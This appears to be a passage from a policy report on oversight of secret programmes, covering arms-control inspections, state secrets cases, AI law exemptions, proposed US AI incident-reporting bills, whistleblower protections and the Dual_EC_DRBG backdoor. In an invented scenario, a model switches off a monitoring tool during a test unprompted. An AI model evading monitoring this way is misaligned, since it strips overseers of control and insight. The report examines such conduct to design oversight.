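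Britain and the United States privately raised Pasechnik's account with the Soviet leadership, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. At one, they found a steel chamber that seemed designed for testing small explosive devices, with marks on its walls that their hosts could not convincingly explain. At another, an employee mentioned work on smallpox, which senior officials then denied. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but the Soviet government admitted nothing.

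### Why the trilateral process stalled

In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme and ordered it to stop. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a system of visits, which became known as the trilateral process. Each country could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Visits to military sites would follow once the three governments had agreed on rules for them.

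British and American teams visited several Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain. No more visits followed. The three governments kept negotiating for a few more years but never agreed on the rules for military sites.

One problem was that Russia wanted the same inspection rights that it gave. This was fair in principle but awkward in practice, because the two Western countries had ended their offensive programmes decades earlier. Russian inspectors visited drug companies, including a plant in Indiana that the US government had built for biological weapons during the Second World War and that Pfizer had long since taken over, and they treated the plant's history as grounds for suspicion. The visits exposed private firms to foreign inspectors but did little to establish what Russia had done with its own programme, which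 was the main question.

The military sites mattered most, but Russia had the strongest reasons to protect them. Some of the officers who had run the Soviet programme were still in authority, and Yeltsin put one of its former leaders in charge of dismantling it. The British and American governments also had other priorities in Russia, such as securing nuclear weapons and supporting Yeltsin, and were reluctant to start a public quarrel. They had kept the matter quiet from the beginning, so few voters or legislators were pressing for results.

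Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its annual reports that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme. Russia denies this, and no inspector has the access needed to check.

### Chemical plants and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a verification system, unlike the biological treaty. Its members must declare their chemical weapons and many of their civilian chemical plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, check the declarations.

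The organisation completed its 3,000th industry inspection during the 2010s, according to Diplomat Magazine. It planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, compared with 241 a year before the pandemic. Of the 200, 130 were for plants that make ordinary organic chemicals but might be able to switch to making weapons. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so most go years between visits. But their managers know that inspectors may come without anyone first accusing the plant of anything.

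Inspectors can enter sensitive sites because the treaty allows managed access, which lets staff hide unrelated secrets while answering the inspectors' question. Staff may lock away documents, cover equipment and log out of computers. They may also limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals, and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If they keep inspectors out of part of the site, they must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing illegal is happening there.

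If inspectors suspected that Larch was filling munitions with its toxin, Larch could cover the masks and withhold the results that show where they leak. It would still have to let the inspectors look for filling equipment, compare its toxin stock with its records and question the staff. The inspectors could leave fairly confident that Larch was not making weapons, without learning how to defeat an army mask.

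Managed access works best when inspectors have a narrow question to answer. A chemical test can show whether a tank contains nerve agent. Whether germ research is defensive is harder to establish because it depends partly on intent, and the documents that would show intent may be the ones the site's operators want to hide. Biological weapons work also leaves less evidence, because someone can destroy most of a stock of microbes and regrow it from the small amount that remains. This is one reason why it would be hard to copy the chemical weapons inspection system for biological weapons.

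### The inspection nobody has requested

The treaty allows a challenge inspection when routine visits cannot settle a suspicion. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host country may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council can vote to block a request they consider frivolous or abusive. The host may take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it inside the perimeter, which leaves time to negotiate managed access but also to remove evidence.

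No country is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. A government that requests one has to reveal some of its suspicions, and perhaps how it came by them. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim to have proved its innocence and may ask for an inspection in return. Members have preferred to raise their doubts privately. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but probably less with each year that passes without one.

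The United States has also weakened the right on its own territory. Its law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty has no such exception, and other countries could use the American law as an excuse to refuse inspections too. The president's power resembles the Secretary of Defense's power over the inspector general, but a refusal would also affect more than 190 other members of the treaty.

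Syria's former government left parts of its chemical weapons programme out of its declaration. It joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile, but inspectors found gaps in its account for years. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) reports that new information supports its earlier conclusion that the former government concealed the extent of its programme. Working with the new authorities, its teams visited eight undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026. A sample from an earlier visit to one of them had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. As with Project Coast, outsiders learned more only after the people responsible had lost power.

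### What makes inspections work

None of these inspectorates can stop the work they examine. They can only inform someone who can.

| Inspectorate | What starts an inspection | What inspectors may see | Who hears the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Inspector General | The office's own decision, a complaint or a request from Congress | DoD records, unless the Secretary forbids it | DoD, Congress and sometimes the public |
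| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nothing special at five sites, where inspectors work every day | By law, whatever the Board considers necessary | The Secretary of Energy, Congress and the public |
| Trilateral process | A request from one of three governments | Non-military sites only | The three governments |
| Routine chemical inspections | A yearly plan based on declarations | Declared plants, with managed access | The inspected country and the OPCW, mostly in confidence |
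| Challenge inspections | A request from another member | Any site, with managed access | The countries involved and the executive council |

A permanent right of entry seems to help most. Resident inspectors and routine chemical inspectors can visit without accusing anyone, so their visits carry little political risk. The trilateral process and challenge inspections both require a government to make a request. Governments soon stopped making requests under the trilateral process and have never requested a challenge inspection. Permanent access also lets inspectors learn what normal work looks like, so they more easily notice when a laboratory suddenly handles far more material than usual.

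Technical staff matter because a site's managers can explain away almost anything to a visitor who does not understand it. The experts who visited Biopreparat in 1991 knew enough to doubt what their hosts told them about the steel chamber. But their expertise gave them no power over the Soviet government, and the Pantex review stalled even though the Board's engineers knew exactly which documents they wanted.

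Inspectors' findings have force when people outside the inspected agency hear them. The 2018 order lasted only about two years because the Board could complain to Congress and the public. The British and American teams, which reported in secret to governments that wanted good relations with Moscow, never got into the military laboratories. A classified programme cannot publish every finding, but the Board's weekly reports show that inspectors can tell the public a good deal about a secret site without giving away weapons designs.

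The cases are few, and the countries differ as much as the inspectorates do. A body like the Board would probably have achieved little in the Soviet Union, where no independent legislature could have defended it. Even in the United States, a legal right of entry has worked only when someone was willing to enforce it. The Board's right was the same in March 2026 as in February, but its staff could not see the Pantex documents unless the Secretary of Energy respected the law or Congress insisted on it.

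## Disclosure duties and their exemptions

A disclosure duty requires an agency or contractor to report facts it already has to a regulator, a legislature, another state or the public. This is much cheaper than sending inspectors to find those facts, and it can work where no inspector has a clearance. But it relies on the honesty of people who may be reporting their own mistakes.

A disclosure duty has five parts: who must report, what event triggers the report, the deadline, the recipient and the penalty for not reporting. Many American defence contractors have such a duty. A standard contract clause requires them to tell the Department of Defense (DoD) within 72 hours of discovering that a hacker has broken into a system that holds certain sensitive defence information. A company that does not report can lose the contract. If it knowingly lies to get paid, the False Claims Act also lets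 the government recover three times its losses.

A flaw in any one part of a disclosure duty can make it nearly worthless. Suppose some of the toxin powder escapes from the test chamber at Larch Aerosols, the fictional contractor. If the law requires a report only when someone falls ill, Larch does not have to report an escape that harms nobody. If the report goes only to the office that ordered the tests, the neighbours are not told. Secrecy mostly affects who can receive the report, since the duty remains in law but hardly anyone is legally allowed to be told.

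### The burn pits at Groom Lake

The Air Force has long tested secret aircraft at Area 51, a base beside Groom Lake, a dry lake bed in Nevada. In 1994 a group of former civilian workers sued, alleging that staff at the base had burned hazardous waste in open trenches and that the smoke had damaged the workers' skin and lungs. Two of the workers, Robert Frost and Walter Kasza, had died by 1995, and the cases are named after their widows. Other plaintiffs sued anonymously.

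The workers relied on the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main American law on hazardous waste. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to inspect federal waste sites and make the results public, and it lets citizens sue to enforce the rules, but not for compensation. The workers wanted the burning to stop and wanted to know what they had breathed so that doctors could treat them. They brought one case against defence officials over the burning and another against Carol Browner, the head of the EPA, over the agency's failure to inspect the base and publish its findings.

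After the workers sued the EPA, the agency inspected the base, and in August 1995 a federal judge ruled that it had to publish the results unless the president granted an exemption. President Clinton granted one that September. The law allows exemptions for a year at a time if they are "in the paramount interest of the United States", and the president must report each one to Congress with the reasons. Clinton's order excused the base from disclosing classified information to unauthorised people, but not from the rules on handling waste. Clinton and later presidents kept renewing the exemption.

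In the case about the burning itself, the government invoked the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. The Secretary of the Air Force, Sheila Widnall, told the court that the secrets included some environmental data. Such data can be sensitive because residues in the soil could reveal what an aircraft's radar-absorbing skin is made of. The workers replied that Congress had already provided a way to protect such sites. If the Air Force could not obey the waste law safely, the president could exempt the base and answer to Congress for the exemption.

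A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Kasza v. Browner* in January 1998. It held that the presidential exemption did not replace the privilege, and that the case could not go ahead without exposing secrets, even if individual details looked harmless. Later that year, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

The waste rules therefore still applied at Groom Lake, and EPA inspectors with clearances could enter. But the workers, who had the strongest reason to insist on oversight, learned nothing, and no court ever decided whether the burning had happened as they described. The government could have given a list of the chemicals to a doctor with a clearance, who could have treated the workers without telling them what was on it, but neither the exemption nor the privilege required this.

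Congress is still dealing with a version of this problem. *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) reproduces the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, which has a section on medical screening for members of the armed forces who served at classified locations. The section's title does not mention civilian workers like those at Groom Lake.

### The state secrets privilege and the A-12

The modern state secrets privilege comes from a 1953 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Reynolds*. A bomber carrying secret electronic equipment had crashed in 1948, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The court ruled that the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, but should not automatically insist on seeing the document. The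 report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. In 2005, an appeals court still refused to reopen the case because officials could have honestly believed that details about the aircraft would help an enemy.

The privilege can also leave a dispute between the government and its contractors unresolved. In 1988 the Navy signed a fixed-price contract worth about $4.8 billion with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for carriers. The design grew too heavy and the program fell far behind schedule. In January 1991 the Navy terminated the contract for default and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion it had already paid.

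The companies sued, arguing that they were late because the government had withheld what it had learned about stealth from two earlier secret aircraft, the B-2 and the F-117A. Under American contract law, the government may have a duty to disclose vital knowledge that a contractor cannot get elsewhere, and the contractor can use a failure to do so as a defence. To judge that defence, the trial court would have had to find out what the government knew about stealth. Preparations for trial had already exposed some military secrets, and the court stopped the inquiry after the acting Secretary of the Air Force warned that going further would expose more.

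In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously left both sides where they had been on the day the companies sued. The government could not recover its $1.35 billion, and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion they claimed. Lower courts had found that the companies were not going to deliver on time, but no court could decide whether the government's silence excused them. The two sides settled in 2014, 23 years after the termination. General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, agreed to provide the Navy with $400 million in aircraft and other credits.

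In the A-12 case, the Supreme Court reasoned that both sides knew the risks when they signed a contract involving many secrets. That reasoning is fair for two of the country's largest arms makers, but the Groom Lake workers had no comparable chance to negotiate. Under the A-12 ruling, secrecy also cost the government its claim to a large sum of money. In the Groom Lake case, the government won by invoking the privilege, so it had less reason to look for a way to share some of the facts.

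Something similar could happen with AI on a classified network. If a model picks out the wrong target, DoD might blame the way the company trained it, and the company might reply that DoD never explained how it would use the model. A judge who could not examine the model, the footage or the mission would have no way to decide between them.

### What European AI law leaves out

In the American cases, officials used an exemption to avoid a general duty, while the two main European laws on AI exclude most military uses from their scope.

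The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But Article 2(3) exempts any AI system to the extent that it is sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company.

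The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. For example, a company might sell both an army and the police software that analyses drone footage. Under the Act's introductory text, a product sold for both kinds of purpose must comply, and police work does not count as national security. An army's use of a civilian product for defence, however, falls outside the Act. If the software is a high-risk system, the company would therefore have to report a serious incident discovered by a police force, but not the same fault if it appeared only in an army's operations. The exclusion also mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, so a developer that sells its model in Europe probably keeps its duties even if an army is a customer.

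The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty treats defence and national security differently:

- Under Article 3(4), matters of national defence fall outside the convention altogether.
- Under Article 3(2), countries need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests. The article adds the understanding that these activities will respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.

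"Related to" is a much looser test than the EU's "exclusively", and a government could apply it to a system that also has civilian uses. The human rights condition adds few new obligations, because countries must already obey the human rights treaties they have joined, but domestic critics can cite the condition.

The EU had good reasons to exclude military uses from the AI Act. Member states have kept control of their national security, and many would probably have rejected a law that required them to report on their weapons to Brussels. But the Act takes a less drastic approach to police and border agencies, which must register certain high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that only a few authorities can see. A similar closed register for military AI would at least let someone outside the defence ministry see which systems exist.

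### Three American proposals

The United States has no general law that makes AI suppliers report dangerous behaviour by their models to DoD. Companies with security clearances already have a related duty to run a programme that gathers and reports information about threats from their own staff, according to DCSA (2026), the agency that oversees the security of most defence contractors. But that programme exists mainly to protect classified information, and commercial models are usually not classified. In 2026, Congress considered three ways to fill the gap.

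Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the broadest proposal, S. 4656, in June. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would cover suppliers of frontier AI models whatever the size of their contracts, but only for models that the Secretary of Defense designates. They would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model, a foreign attempt to gain access, tampering with training data or a compromised supplier, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior". The bill's examples of such behaviour include deception, evading safeguards, acting without authorisation and new skills related to chemical or biological weapons.

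These reports would go to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the official who has been moving DoD's classified work to new AI suppliers. The first person to learn of a problem with a supplier would therefore have a stake in the choice of supplier. The bill compensates for this by requiring that copies go to at least six other offices and that the Secretary notify the two Armed Services committees within seven days. The committees would also receive notice of incidents that DoD discovered itself. But the bill also says that nothing in its reporting rules requires disclosure inconsistent with the protection of classified information. DoD could cite that sentence to justify telling the committees very little about a special access program (SAP).

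The same bill would make DoD notify those committees 15 days before it first used AI in a high-risk category such as support for lethal targeting. In extraordinary circumstances, DoD could notify them up to 48 hours after that first use instead. The bill would also ban some uses, including choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

Gillibrand then joined Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, on a narrower bill focused on spies and insiders. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), they introduced it on 29 September, but it drew attention only in October. The bill applies only to companies that have or are seeking DoD contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did.

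Each covered company would describe its security measures, say who can access its models, and list past incidents and "concerning" behaviour (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. The bill has the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines as Gillibrand's. It also calls for voluntary guidance on insider threats. Representative Jackson of Texas had proposed similar guidance for the House defence bill in June, but without any duty to report (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

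The third proposal is section 1501 of the House's annual defence bill. The version a subcommittee released in May (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*) would create a single DoD programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would cover near misses as well as cases in which an AI system does unintended harm, breaks its approved limits or performs much worse than it should. Reports would have to be "prompt", but the text sets no deadline in hours.

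| | Gillibrand's bill | Banks-Gillibrand bill | House section 1501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Suppliers of models the Secretary designates | Large suppliers that meet both money tests | Not specified, though DoD staff and contractors both may |
| Deadline | 72 hours or seven days | 72 hours or seven days | "Prompt" |
| What Congress hears | Each incident, within seven days | Acute national security risks, within seven days | Yearly totals and trends, from 2027 to 2031 |
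| Effect on the model's use | None required by a report | None reported | Fixes must be in place before use continues, in the most serious cases |

Section 1501 has the vaguest deadline and gives Congress the least detail, but it comes closest to halting the use of a system. If an incident calls for a department-wide response, DoD must write a corrective plan, and it must confirm that any fixes in the plan are in place before it continues using the system. The official who runs the programme, appointed by the Secretary, decides which incidents call for such a response.

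The House proposal may also cover more incidents in classified work. If drone software on a secret network flags the wrong truck, DoD's operators may notice, but the supplier may never find out. A duty that falls only on the supplier would leave the mistake unreported, whereas DoD's own staff could report it under section 1501.

### Where the bills stand

None of the three was law on 5 December 2026. The Banks-Gillibrand bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and no vote has been reported on it or on Gillibrand's earlier bill. Both will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, unless Congress first passes them or adds their contents to another bill. The sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, when Gillibrand's party will control the Senate.

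Section 1501 has got further. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists the AI incident programme in the bill that the House passed on 22 July. MeriTalk gives the vote as 219 to 206, while Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) gives 216 to 212. A week before the House vote, Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

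By December some lawmakers feared that the annual defence bill would fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). On 3 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune started the procedure for a package that would keep the government funded and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the text would need to be out that weekend. It was still unclear whether the AI programme had survived the negotiations.

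### An invented theft

Suppose the Banks-Gillibrand bill became law and its regulations were in force by 2028. A fictional company, Tern Systems, has a $150 million contract to supply a model for a classified network. It spent $2 billion on AI research in the three years before the contract, so it meets both tests. It last certified its information on 1 February 2028.

At 9 a.m. on 6 March, Tern's security staff discover that someone has used an engineer's account to copy the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. Tern must tell DoD by 9 a.m. on 9 March. If it takes the full three days, the Secretary of Defense has until 16 March to inform the Armed Services committees. Congress would learn of the breach within ten days of its detection, whereas the discoveries about encryption stayed secret for months in 2026.

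On 8 March, while going through the logs, Tern's staff also notice that the model switched off a monitoring tool during a test without being told to. The managers disagree about whether this is material, and decide on 20 March that it is. The seven-day reporting period starts only with that decision, so a report on 27 March is on time, 19 days after the staff first saw the problem. The committees might not hear about it at all, because The Vanguard USA describes the Secretary's duty to inform them as following only from the 72-hour notices.

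If the managers had decided that the episode was not material, no deadline would have applied. The next certification, due by 1 May, offers some protection because Tern would then have to confirm that its information was complete, including its record of models acting without instructions. Managers who might put off a report indefinitely may be more reluctant to certify something false.

### New secrets and reasons for silence

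One objection to all of these duties is that the reports would be worth stealing. A spy who broke into the right DoD office could read about the weaknesses of every major supplier's models. Senator Banks asked for even more disclosure in an October letter to the government. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he wanted developers to tell DoD which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access to them. That information would be just as useful to China's intelligence services.

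This is a real danger, and Gillibrand's bill increases it by sending each report to so many offices. Better design could reduce it. The first notice needs to include only the kind of incident, when it happened, and which military systems it affects. The technical details could stay on the company's computers, where cleared DoD engineers could read them. The objection is weaker against the duty to disclose itself, since DoD cannot protect a network from a flaw that only the supplier knows about.

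The other objection, that reporting duties reward silence, is harder to answer. The deadlines in both Senate bills start when a company discovers something, so a company that monitors its models closely will have more to report than one that hardly looks, and may therefore appear less safe. Eight companies now compete for DoD's classified work, and Anthropic's experience showed how quickly the department can turn against one of them.

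Section 1501 is meant to address this by protecting people who report in good faith. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that this protection is thin. DoD may not penalise a contractor "on the basis of that report alone", so it could still do so if it can cite another reason as well. The firm also expects that suppliers may become more reluctant to show DoD their unfinished models. Wiley Rein advises contractors and so has reason to stress their worries, but this one is plausible. If suppliers did hold back, DoD would lose the chance to find faults when they are cheapest to fix.

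American aviation handles the problem by having one agency receive reports and another enforce the rules. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. If the mistake was accidental and they reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. A similar arrangement for military AI would send reports first to a body that neither buys models nor picks suppliers. Reports would be harder to keep anonymous with only eight companies, and no regulator should waive the penalty for hiding a theft. But the arrangement would suit near misses and odd behaviour, which companies can most easily persuade themselves not to mention.

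Someone also needs to check the companies that report nothing. The 2026 policy on dangerous biological research allows audits of scientists who report nothing, but neither Gillibrand's bill nor section 1501 provides for such spot checks. DoD could therefore be unable to tell whether a supplier that reports nothing had no incidents or did no monitoring.

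## Whistleblowers, leaks and outside researchers

A disclosure duty falls on a company, and its managers decide what is worth reporting. If the managers at Tern Systems had dismissed the model's odd behaviour as trivial, only the staff who had read the logs could have corrected them. Much of what the public knows about failures in secret programmes came from insiders, including the defectors from Biopreparat and the source behind the letter that led to the Timber Wind audit. American law gives a contractor's employees some protected ways to report problems, which vary depending on who is paying for the work.

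### Reporting a fault on a defence contract

Suppose a chemist at Larch Aerosols realises that the filters in the test chamber are too weak, and the managers do nothing. If Larch is working for the Army, the chemist's main protection is section 4701 of title 10. It bars defence contractors from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe is evidence of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, a breach of the law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The weak filters would probably count as such a danger.

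The law protects the chemist's reports to the company managers who deal with misconduct, the officials who oversee the contract, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the Justice Department, a court, and members of Congress or their committees' staff. The chemist can approach them in any order. But the law does not give any of them a security clearance, and if the tests are a special access program (SAP), few people in Congress are allowed to hear the details. The safest place to go outside the company is therefore the Department of Defense (DoD) Inspector General, whose office has staff trained to examine SAPs.

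If Larch then dismisses the chemist, the chemist has three years to complain to the inspector general. The inspector general should report within 180 days, or up to 360 if the chemist agrees to an extension. PolicyRisk adds that the head of the agency then has 30 days to grant or deny relief. If the chemist gets no relief within 210 days, the chemist can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The court can order Larch to reinstate the chemist and pay the lost wages and legal fees.

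The protection has a gap that matters in secret work, where the customer controls who may enter the building. Larch cannot excuse a reprisal by saying that a DoD official suggested it, but it may have a defence if the official gave a mandatory order within their legal authority. Both houses of Congress have passed bills to close this gap. The House's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) provides that no executive branch official has the authority to request a reprisal, and would also protect workers who refuse an order to break the law.

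The Senate and House versions differ on intelligence work. The Senate version, as reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), would remove section 4701's exemption for intelligence agencies, while the House version excludes intelligence contractors, according to FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. The House debated the Senate bill on 30 November 2026, and the presiding officer judged that it had passed on a voice vote. A member then objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

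Ten days earlier, President Trump had made it riskier for contractors themselves to talk to Congress. Executive Order 14438 requires them to immediately tell the White House and their contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold whatever officials say is privileged, or risk losing their contracts. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) points out that the order cannot override the laws protecting employees. But the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* that those laws do not protect a company that answers Congress. The chemist could therefore lawfully tell a committee something that Larch had orders to withhold.

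### The 1998 route for intelligence work

If the Defense Intelligence Agency had ordered the tests, section 4701 would not apply. The chemist would instead use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which covers contractors' staff as well as federal employees. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, sets out the procedure:

1. The chemist takes an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general or the DoD Inspector General.
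2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and, if so, to send it to the head of the agency.
3. The head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees, with comments.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or reports it inaccurately, the chemist may go to the committees directly. The chemist must first notify the head of the agency, through the inspector general, and follow the agency's instructions for protecting secrets.

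An urgent concern can be a serious problem or breach of the law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal for reporting such things. Differences of opinion about public policy do not qualify, which excludes a common worry about dual-use research, that a lawful and well-run project is unwise. Someone who objected to the CIA's copies of a Soviet germ bomb could have reported an urgent concern by arguing that the copies broke the Biological Weapons Convention, but not by arguing that they would frighten other countries.

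In 2019 an intelligence employee used the procedure to complain about President Trump. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it, after government lawyers advised that the law did not cover it. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and the complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Congress later gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide what counts as urgent. That strengthens the procedure legally, but also makes it depend more on inspectors general, whom a president can dismiss.

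### Protecting the job and the clearance

The 1998 act gave people a way to complain but did not protect them from punishment for doing so. Congress and two presidents' administrations added that protection slowly, and contractors' staff generally waited longest for it.

| Year | Measure | Effect for contractors' staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Whistleblower act | A route to Congress, but no ban on reprisals |
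| 2010 | Law creating an inspector general for all the intelligence agencies | A general ban on reprisals for going to that office |
| 2012 | Presidential Policy Directive 19 | No mention of contractors |
| 2014 | Law based on the directive | Protection for federal employees only |
| 2014, updated 2016 | Intelligence Community Directive 120 | Protection for clearances, but not jobs |
| 2018 | Amendment to the 2014 law | Protection for jobs |

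Losing a clearance is as serious for a contractor's employee as losing the job, because the work requires a clearance. To challenge the loss, the employee first asks the agency's inspector general to review the decision. According to ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?*, a guide from the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, the employee then has 60 days to request a panel of three outside inspectors general. The intelligence community's inspector general decides whether to convene one, and the panel has 270 days to rule. DeVine notes that even if the employee wins, the agency only has to consider the panel's advice. The agency can also defeat a claim by showing that it would probably have taken the same action anyway, and the 2014 law does not let employees take clearance disputes to court. In *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, the Project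 On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls such protections "toothless" without independent enforcement.

The few publicly available figures support that criticism. In 2018 *The Daily Beast* described an unpublished review of 190 reprisal complaints at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had upheld one, after 742 days, and a complaint from 2010 was still undecided. Some of the other 189 were surely weak, since people facing dismissal for good reasons also complain. The review also predates the 2018 protection for contractors, and no comparable public count shows whether things have improved.

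Employees may also achieve little even when their complaints are justified. In 2002 three former National Security Agency (NSA) employees and a former congressional aide complained to the DoD Inspector General about Trailblazer, an expensive NSA data-analysis programme. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave the auditors evidence. The auditors' 2004 report supported much of the complaint, but the public saw only a heavily censored version, released in 2011. Drake had meanwhile talked to a newspaper reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with offences carrying up to 35 years in prison. They dropped those charges the next year, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

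### AI workers and dangers that are not yet illegal

Many people who build frontier AI models have neither a clearance nor a government contract to complain about. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

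Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with five co-sponsors from both parties on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report an "AI violation" or a security weakness that could let a foreign power or someone else steal the technology. An "AI violation" includes both lawbreaking and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. A worker who suffered a reprisal could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

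The bill has wide support but has not become law. It has been with the Senate's health and labour committee since its introduction. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) forecast that Congress would sit for only about three weeks in December, which leaves little time to pass the bill before it lapses.

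The bill would add less protection for staff at the eight companies with classified DoD agreements, because section 4701 already protects those who report a danger on a defence contract. It would help more with company secrets, such as the encryption weaknesses that AI developers found in 2026. But the danger would still have to be specific, which is hard to show for a capability that nobody has yet misused. The bill would also protect only reports made inside the company or to the government. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants it to also cover public warnings when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

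### The random-number generator with a hidden key

People with no access to a secret programme can sometimes find a problem by studying what it releases. The best-documented example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four such methods. The NSA had promoted it, although it was far slower than the others and researchers had already found a slight bias in its output.

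The generator keeps a secret number and uses two constants, P and Q, published in the standard. At each step it multiplies the secret number by Q and releases most of the result as its random output. It also multiplies the secret number by P to get the next secret number.

Suppose Q were 5, P were 35 and the secret number were 3. The output would be 15 and the next secret number 105. Someone who knew that P is seven times Q could multiply the output by seven to get the next secret number, and from then on predict everything the generator produced.

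With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the seven by dividing 35 by 5. But P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy and recovering that number from the result is practically impossible. Only someone who had created one constant by multiplying the other would know the link between them. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can quickly test against the next output.

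Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, explained this in a short conference talk in August 2007. They showed that the attack worked, using constants they had chosen themselves. They did not accuse anyone of planting a back door, and said they did not know whether the designer had been aware of the problem. The security writer Bruce Schneier soon advised people not to use the generator. NIST nevertheless kept it in the standard for years, and the security company RSA kept it as the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other firms built into their products.

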